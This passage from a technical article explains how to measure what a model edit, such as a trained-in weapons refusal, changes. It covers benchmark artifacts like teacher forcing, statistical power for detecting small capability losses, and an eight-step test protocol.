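Whose text the developer measures also matters. CrispEdit's constraint is a KL divergence too, but it averages over Wikipedia text, so it limits changes in how the model continues that text, not in the answers the model writes itself. A limit on KL divergence also applies to answers sampled at the model's ordinary probabilities, while many benchmarks take the most probable token at every step. If an edit lowers the probability of the right token from 50.1% to 49.9% and one wrong token has all the remaining probability,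 the divergence is less than 0.00001, but the model's benchmark answer changes from right to wrong.

### Tests that give away the answer

Where no guarantee applies, developers depend on tests, and a badly designed test can make an edit look far better than it is. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for writing new facts into language models. The usual tests gave success rates of about 96%. When the researchers asked an edited Llama 2 model ordinary questions and let it answer freely, the average success rate across six methods was 38.5%.

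One cause is *teacher forcing*. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester gives the model the question and the correct answer, and the model predicts each answer token from the correct tokens before it. An early mistake therefore can't lead to later ones. The usual tests also cut off the model's output at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The table shows the scores for plain fine-tuning and two specialised editing methods, ROME and MEMIT.

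| How the test works | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, scored by matching tokens | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Model writes the answer, cut at the correct length, scored by matching tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| The same, but a language model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Model writes and stops by itself, and a language model judges the answer | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

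The point where a test cuts off the model's output makes the largest difference, because edited models often give the right answer and then keep generating text. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A test that cuts off the output after "April 1st" counts this as correct.

A safety test that checks only the first words of a response can fail in the same way, because a model may apologise and then comply. Capability tests that compare the probabilities of a few listed answers have a similar weakness, because a model can rank those answers correctly and still write incoherent text.

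### How small a loss can a test detect?

Even a fair test may contain too few questions. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of a score, the typical size of its chance error, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,319) ≈ 1.1 percentage points.

The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times that of a single score, or about 1.6 points, so comparing them would not reliably detect a real loss of one point.

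*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing the two models question by question, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Only the questions where their results differ then add noise. If the results differ on 5% of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the standard error falls to √(0.05 / 1,319), or about 0.6 points.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an exact test. If a change to the model is harmless, a question whose result changes is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like a coin toss. Suppose an edited model loses 40 GSM8K problems and gains 27, a net loss of one percentage point. Tossing 67 coins gives at least 40 heads about 7% of the time, so the loss could still be chance. With about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues detected a loss of only 0.3 percentage points in a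 Llama model with 70 billion weights.

They also found that rounding errors changed 1.3% to 2.8% of results when they ran the same model again or on different hardware. A changed answer is therefore not in itself a sign of damage. But an edited model that stops solving 100 problems and starts solving 100 others passes this test, so a developer who cares about particular abilities also has to check which problems it stopped solving.

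Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a formula for planning such a test. If the two models' results differ on a share ρ of m questions, the test will detect a loss at least four times in five if the loss is at least about

2.8 × √(ρ / m).

With ρ at 5%, the smallest reliably detectable loss is 1.7 points on GSM8K, 2.8 points with 500 questions and 4.4 points with 200, the number CrispEdit's evaluation used for each capability. Reliably detecting a one-point loss takes about 3,900 questions.

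These figures assume that the questions are independent. Many reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one such test.

Failing to find a loss also doesn't show that any loss is small, because a very small test will almost never find one. The developer should set a limit on the acceptable loss before testing, and accept the edit only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With a limit of one percentage point and ρ at 5%, the test needs about 3,100 questions to give a harmless edit an 80% chance of passing.

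Rare failures are even harder to detect. If an edited model shows no new failures in 500 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, because a model failing that often has a 5% chance of passing all 500. That rate would produce 6,000 failures in a million conversations. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. A developer may learn little more from 500 rewordings of ten requests than from ten tests.

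### A test protocol for a safety edit

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse help with making weapons, and wants to know what else changed. The evidence so far suggests a procedure like this:

1. Fix the prompts, the scoring and the largest acceptable loss for each skill before looking at any results, and work out how many questions that requires. The wording of the prompts needs fixing because Zhuang and colleagues found that changing the template alone moved MMLU scores by 2 to 10 points.

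2. Check the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares a model with itself, which should show no difference. The earlier method that it adapts also included cases with a known difference, which a sound test should find. For a safety edit, the second check could use a copy of the model that the developer has damaged slightly on purpose.

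3. Include rare skills as well as broad benchmarks, particularly skills close to the forbidden behaviour. Here those might be industrial chemistry, the history of warfare, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Arithmetic and obscure facts belong on the list too, since they seem to depend on directions that look flat on average. If a skill has only 20 questions and the edited model gets them all right, its failure rate could still be 14%.

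4. Put the same questions to both models, let them write full answers and stop by themselves, and keep every result. Test each skill separately as well as all of them together, because a pooled score can hide the collapse of one skill. With 20 skills, about one will seem to get worse by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Kübler and colleagues deal with this by comparing the largest drop with the largest that chance would produce.

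5. Sample several answers to each question. In an example by Miller, four answers per question halve the variance of the score. Dangerous requests need many more, because a model that complies 1% of the time has only a 10% chance of doing so in ten tries, but a 63% chance in a hundred.

6. Measure the KL divergence on a large sample of ordinary user prompts and read the answers that changed most. This needs no answer key, so it can reveal damage to abilities that nobody put on the list.

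7. Repeat the tests with the edit at a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its strength, and also at one and a half times. If half the edit causes more than half of the full rise in capability loss, there is a barrier on the way. The strongest version shows whether the model is close to an edge that its scores don't yet reveal. If the developer picks the best strength from these results, the final scores should come from fresh questions.

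8. Fine-tune copies of the edited model on harmless data, then test refusals and capabilities again. Use several datasets, since the deliberately fragile models described earlier stayed mostly safe after a step on school mathematics but not after one on general instructions. Try both small and large amounts of data, and train all the weights as well as LoRA adapters. Give the unedited model the same training, so that the edit doesn't get the blame for damage that fine-tuning would have done anyway.
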